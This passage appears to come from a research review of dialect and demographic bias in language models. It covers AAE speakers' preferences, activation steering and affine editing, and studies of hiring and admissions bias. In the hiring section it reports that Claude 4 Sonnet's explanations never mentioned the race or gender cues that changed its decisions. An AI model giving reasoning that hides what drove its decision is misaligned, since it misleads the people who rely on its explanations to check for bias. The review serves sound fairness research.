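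*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on generated conversations in nine national varieties of English. The model's accuracy at identifying the variety of real texts rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. This could help a shopping assistant recognize that a British user who orders "pants" wants underwear. But better recognition doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because a model that identifies dialects more reliably could also apply stereotypes about their speakers more reliably.

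*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that fine-tuning was less effective than steering at getting models to continue AAE text in AAE, which is again a test of style rather than equal treatment. Kondapally and colleagues made the most direct attempt at equal treatment by training Llama to give AAE tweets the same ratings as their SAE versions, with mixed results.

Preference pairs could target the accuracy gap more directly. Researchers could write each question in both dialects and pair both versions with the same two answers, marking the correct one as preferred. This would reward the model for understanding AAE without requiring it to reply in AAE. They could then test the model on new questions written by AAE speakers. None of these studies tried this approach.

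### Whether speakers want replies in their own dialect

The best evidence on what AAE speakers want comes from *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE. Participants answered difficult questions about two short videos, such as what color someone's watch was. A simulated assistant suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE for the other, and participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory.

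Participants accepted slightly more suggestions from the SAE assistant than from the AAE assistant (d = 0.12). They also trusted the SAE assistant more (d = 0.19), found it less frustrating (d = 0.21) and preferred it overall (d = 0.44). The AAE assistant didn't feel significantly more like a social companion. These figures cover only the roughly 80% of participants who recognized that the assistant was using AAE.

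Their comments help explain the preference. Some thought the AAE sounded unnatural or mocking, and one disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others said SAE was clearer or more professional. But some enjoyed the AAE, including one who wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking."

GPT-4 had written the AAE suggestions from SAE originals, so participants may have been rejecting poor AAE rather than AAE in general. In a second part of *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the presence of AAE features at 1.18 in GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews and at 0.18 in what the speakers had said. On average they didn't find these continuations mocking, but they found Llama 3's continuations of tweets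 slightly mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the originals). Models can therefore write AAE that many speakers accept, but they may use more AAE features than people do.

The amount of dialect seems to matter. In Finch and colleagues' experiment, ratings of text chatbots fell as the AAE became heavier. The heaviest version respelled many words to imitate pronunciation, which the researchers think made it seem exaggerated. Only 12 students rated the text chatbots, and they read finished conversations rather than taking part in them. Eight students rated the spoken chatbots, and the most successful one combined an African American voice with standard wording.

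A chatbot may also need to leave out dialect features that its users do use. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers, including linguists, which grammatical features of their varieties a chatbot should use in its replies. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard catalog. They all agreed that people often say "like" mid-sentence but that a chatbot shouldn't. AAE wasn't one of the nine varieties, but if its speakers feel the same way, the user's own rate of dialect, which calibrated pairs try to match, is the wrong target.

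Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide when a model should use their variety, and they didn't ask outside participants to rate the retrained model's replies. One option in the *My LLM might Mimic AAE* survey was a system that automatically detects and adapts to the user's variety. Participants were more open to this for text messages than in other situations, and they preferred standard English for email.

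Letting users choose the dialect of the replies would fit these preferences better than matching it automatically. This might not need retraining, since OLMo-2-7B could already write in AAE when the prompt named the dialect. But Fleisig and colleagues found more stereotyping when they told a model to imitate its users, so a company would need AAE speakers to check the replies before it offered this choice.

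## Editing race, gender and dialect inside the model

Preference training changes a model permanently and needs thousands of examples. Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. If they can find the part of the activations that represents a person's race, gender or dialect, they can try to remove it before it affects the answer, whichever cue it came from.

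### Finding a direction and removing it

A token's activations at one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space. To find one for race, researchers run the model on prompts with White names and on prompts with Black names, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

d = (average with White names) − (average with Black names)

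Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1. For any activations v, the product v · u is their position along that direction. Three edits are common:

- Steering: v′ = v + αu
- Ablation: v′ = v − (v · u)u
- Affine editing: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Steering moves every activation the same distance, α, along the direction. Ablation sets each activation's position along the direction to zero, and affine editing sets it to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

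Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, with averages of (7.5, 10) for White names and (4.5, 6) for Black names. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 12.5 and 7.5 along u, so b is 10. The edits would have these effects on a single résumé:

| Edit | With a White name | With a Black name |
|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 9) | (5, 5) |
| Steering, α = 5 | (11, 13) | (8, 9) |
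| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Affine editing | (6.8, 7.4) | (6.8, 7.4) |

Ablation and affine editing both make the two versions identical, so later layers can't process them differently. Ablation moves them much further from their original values than affine editing does, possibly to values that never occurred in training. Steering both versions by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. To close a gap by steering, a developer would have to steer the groups by different amounts, which requires knowing each person's group.

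### Users whose interests don't match their stated identity

When a user states an identity, the developer knows which way to steer the model. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stating an identity overrides a stereotype and whether steering can help when it doesn't. They simulated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user gave an introduction, with or without stating an identity, and then asked six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, the requests fit a stereotype of a group other than the user's, as when a man asked about clothing design.

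The researchers trained linear probes on the introductions and applied them again at the end of the conversation. The probes could also answer "no information". These are the percentages of conversations in which the probe chose the gender that fit the topics:

| Topics | User's introduction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | No gender | 92.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
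| Stereotypically female | Man | 41.4 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| Stereotypically male | No gender | 71.9 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Stereotypically male | Woman | 29.4 | 38.6 | 6.4 |

Stating a gender cut stereotyped classifications by more than half in Gemma, though many remained, and made them more common in Llama. A likely reason is that Llama's probe mostly returned "no information" for users who hadn't stated a gender, and a statement led it to assign one. For race, Llama's probe nearly always classified Black users correctly, whatever they discussed. When Black users discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics with Gemma, the probe classified them as Hispanic 74.2% of the time and as Black 23.9%.

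The probes may have been detecting the topic of conversation rather than the model's inference about the user. They were trained on introductions such as "I'm a Hispanic man", so several questions about Hispanic food could produce the same output. Gemma's probe also assigned a gender to about 96% of users who had neither stated one nor discussed a stereotyped topic.

The models' answers changed less than you would expect from the probe results. For each trait, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked five questions whose answers could depend on identity, such as which books represent the user's background, and counted explicit mentions of each group. For the Black users whom Gemma's probe usually classified as Hispanic, just 1.8% of answers mentioned only Hispanic people. Gender stereotypes affected the answers more. For men, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only women or female pronouns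 rose from 0.6% after neutral topics to 8.6% after stereotypically female ones. For non-binary users, it rose from 13.5% to 26.3%. The count misses any stereotype that doesn't name a group.

### Steering toward the stated identity

To correct the models, the researchers added the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations at ten of the later layers. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned only the stated gender, before and after steering:

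| User and topics | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male topics | 41.4 → 68.5 | 54.2 → 86.6 | 26.2 → 91.7 |
| Man, female topics | 46.4 → 81.4 | 63.3 → 65.8 | 32.2 → 83.0 |
| Non-binary, female topics | 31.4 → 76.1 | 69.1 → 61.5 | 60.4 → 75.5 |
| Non-binary, male topics | 26.7 → 72.6 | 69.2 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 72.4 |

For men and women, steering eliminated answers that mentioned only the wrong gender in all three models. It worked less well for non-binary users, and in Llama it made their stated gender less likely to appear. The paper's main text reports that the stated group became the model's top prediction in more than 77% of conversations, but the appendix gives 53 to 55% for non-binary users of Llama.

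Steering also did more than undo the stereotypes. When women discussed neutral topics with OLMo, 34.4% of answers mentioned only their gender, compared with 91.7% after steering. For White users, the corresponding figures were 12.5% and about 90%, respectively. The study counts these increases as a success because identity might matter to the questions it used. A user asking about a headache might not want an answer that keeps mentioning their race. At the highest strength shown, Gemma's story about a male user broke down into a single repeated phrase. Van Koevering and Field had similar trouble when they steered a small Llama model toward a more direct style.

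The experiment doesn't show that steering works better than a reminder from the user. The simulated users stated their identity once, six exchanges before the test question, while the steering acted as the model answered. The study didn't test having the user write "I'm a man" again in the last message.

Steering did little to help users who would rather not state an identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models toward "no information" for users who had discussed stereotyped topics without stating a group, but this often increased mentions of the stereotyped group. In Llama, mentions of Hispanic people after stereotypically Hispanic topics rose from 34.3% to 42.0%. Ablation or affine editing would in principle suit these users better, because neither requires a target group.

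### Admissions and hiring in small models

Two other studies removed differences between groups instead of steering the model toward one group. Both concern applicants described in a prompt, not users. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B profiles of made-up applicants to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. Each profile listed a few qualifications and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White Americans. The model had to answer yes or no for each applicant.

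They compared the decisions for the same qualifications under the four kinds of name:

bias score = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A profile that the model accepts under three names and rejects under the fourth contributes 43.3, and one that gets the same decision under all four names contributes 0. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions and 8.6 on hiring, generally favoring White and Asian names.

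Telling the models to be fair often made their decisions worse. The sentence "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised Gemma's bias score to 19.6 on admissions and 20.3 on hiring. An instruction that it was "very important" for demographics not to influence the decision made Gemma reject almost everyone, and most of the fairness instructions made Llama accept almost everyone. The researchers also tracked the acceptance rate, because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score.

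These models were already poor judges of applicants. Gemma admitted about 55% of them, even though the admissions prompt described a university with a 1% acceptance rate. The researchers also chose prompts that produced a racial gap, in order to study how one arises. The results are evidence that fairness instructions can backfire in small models, but they can't be used to estimate how large the gaps usually are.

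For the internal edit, Nguyen and Tan trained a search procedure to find a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions among the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's activations. Copying the values in this subspace from one applicant's prompt to another's should have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names, and at the best layers it did about 85% of the time. They then either replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, which resembles affine editing, or deleted them, which resembles ablation.

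Deleting the subspace cut the admissions score to 2.6 but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Averaging was safer. The table shows its effect on Gemma, including three tests in which the researchers took the subspace from admissions and used it elsewhere:

| Where the subspace came from | Where they used it | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 | +5.0 points |
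| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 | +2.3 points |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, profiles in sentences | Admissions, profiles as lists | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, race implied by name | Admissions, race stated | 22.3 → 4.8 | +20.5 points |

Averaging shrank and reversed the admissions gap. Gemma accepted 62.0% of White applicants and 49.8% of Black applicants before averaging, and 57.5% of White applicants and 62.8% of Black applicants afterwards.

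The researchers conclude that the subspace transferred from admissions to hiring but not to lists or stated races. Even the transfer to hiring is uncertain, because deleting 500 random directions in place of the subspace lowered the score from 7.3 to 4.0. With lists, the edit left Gemma accepting only about 4% of applicants. With stated races, replacing all the activations at that layer with their average worked about as well as averaging race alone, so the improvement may have had little to do with race. In Llama, the edit reduced bias by 32% on admissions, failed on hiring and transferred even less.

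Stating race in the prompt also reversed the original bias. Gemma accepted White applicants most often when only a name suggested their race, but it accepted 18.8% of White applicants and 57.0% of Black applicants when the prompt stated their race. A developer who had used only one of these cues to find the direction for race inside the model would have had little reason to expect the result with the other cue.

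### Larger models and realistic hiring prompts

The edit in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) transferred much better. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

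With a short prompt like those in earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work, and interview rates differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

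The gaps always favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description hardly changed the result. Having the commercial models explain their reasoning first removed the gap for Meta, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates, so an employer who tested a simpler version of its prompt would have missed it.

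Reading Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations wouldn't have revealed the gap either. Changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed the model's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning mentioned neither trait.

Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using the artificial decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic. They applied affine editing at every layer and token in four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The gaps in the realistic prompts usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. Because the directions came from prompts quite unlike real résumés, this result is better evidence of transfer than anything in the Gemma 2B experiments.

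The edit also worked when college affiliation suggested a candidate's race. The researchers removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership in an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The resulting gaps, of up to 7.6 points, favored the historically Black colleges, and the edit again reduced them to low levels. The colleges may also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but a direction learned from other signs of race would be unlikely to remove a gap caused by those differences.

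It isn't clear why this edit transferred and the earlier one mostly didn't. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer and token, and removed one direction per trait, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token and changed 500 directions. An experiment that varied these choices one at a time could show which mattered.

### What the edit costs

The edit lowered scores on MMLU exam questions by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Ablation had made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers, so the researchers chose affine editing. They also scaled each number in d by how much it normally varies, which made the drop in Gemma 3's scores smaller.

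Exam questions don't test whether a model still recognizes a good applicant after the edit. The edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8% where there was little bias to correct. This is reassuring, but a model can accept the same number of applicants and choose different ones. The researchers had no independent measure of which applicants deserved an interview.

This kind of edit also requires access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in the closed models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could edit only the open models. An employer that uses a closed model would depend on the company that runs it to make the edit.

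There is little reason to keep race in a hiring tool's activations, but a chatbot user who asks about historically Black colleges or the military draft needs the model to use race or gender. Neither study tested whether an edited model could still do that. They also didn't test whether the direction for an applicant's race is the same as the direction for the user's race, which is the one needed to edit a chatbot.

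*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces part of the effect of demographics on hiring decisions to the way post-training changes a model's internal encoding of them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that steering along a direction for expertise changed how often models hired people. The internal signals behind hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The researchers interpret this as evidence that tests of behavior underestimate bias. However, an internal difference may also have no effect on a decision, so developers need to test decisions as well as activations.

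### Whether dialect has a direction

Dialect is spread across a message's grammar, vocabulary and spelling, unlike a name or a college, which takes up only a few words. Affine editing would work on dialect only if a small number of directions captured most of the effect of these features. Suppose u in the earlier example is a direction for dialect, and the SAE version of a message has activations of (8, 9) while the AAE version has (5.8, 4.4). Affine editing changes them to (6.8, 7.4) and (7.6, 6.8). This reduces the distance between them from about 5.1 to 1, but the remaining difference, which is perpendicular to u, can still affect later layers.

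*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives some evidence that one direction per layer captures a useful part of AAE. The researchers averaged the differences between 7,000 AAE tweets and their SAE translations inside six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, then steered toward AAE at four layers. After an AAE opening, the models chose an AAE continuation over an SAE one 30 to 44% of the time without steering and 50 to 66% of the time with it. Examples of matching continuations in the prompt raised the rate by only 5 to 10 points.

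The models' measured preference for SAE wording fell by only 7 to 21%. All four groups of AAE features examined contributed to the preference, with double negatives such as "ain't nobody" having the largest effect. This would be expected if a single direction captures only part of the dialect.

Steering four randomly chosen layers also produced much of the improvement. In Phi-4, the bias measure fell from 60.6 to 52.4 with random layers and to 48.2 with the selected ones. These comparisons all used the same dialect direction, so they don't show how much steering along a random direction would have reduced bias.

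The side effects were mostly small. Scores on exam questions and mathematics problems changed by no more than 2.5 points, although one model, Phi-3, became noticeably worse at predicting SAE. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also found the steered text exaggerated less often than the unsteered text.

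*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reported a compatible result for Arabic. Individual neurons linked to a dialect accounted for only part of that dialect's direction in the activations, and steering along the whole direction controlled the dialect of the output more reliably than changing those neurons.

Both studies steered models toward a dialect, which is different from making a model treat two dialects alike. The closest test of equal treatment was whether a model gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label. The labels matched for 51 to 80% of pairs before steering, depending on the model, and for 63 to 86% after. None of the tests involved medical advice, salaries or hiring.

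Removing a model's dialect direction could change the meaning of a message if the model represents the difference between habitual "be" and "is" partly along that direction. The edit also can't teach the model what an unfamiliar phrase means, so it might reduce prejudice against AAE speakers without making the answers they get more accurate.

A good test would find the dialect direction using some features of African American English (AAE), then apply affine editing to messages by AAE speakers that contain other AAE features. Researchers would compare the resulting health advice and job decisions with those for Standard American English (SAE). They would also include casual SAE to check whether the edit removed informality rather than dialect.

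Editing a model's representation of race is unlikely to substitute for editing its representation of dialect. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, OLMo-2 never classified AAE writers as Black but still recommended lower salaries to them. In Törnberg's experiment, models slightly favored people with Black names and strongly disfavored people who wrote in AAE. If both cues acted only through a single direction for race, they should have shifted the decision the same way. If AAE also gives writers a small advantage through that direction, removing the direction would remove the advantage that partly offsets the dialect penalty. A developer who edited race and tested the result only with names could therefore widen the gap for AAE speakers without noticing.
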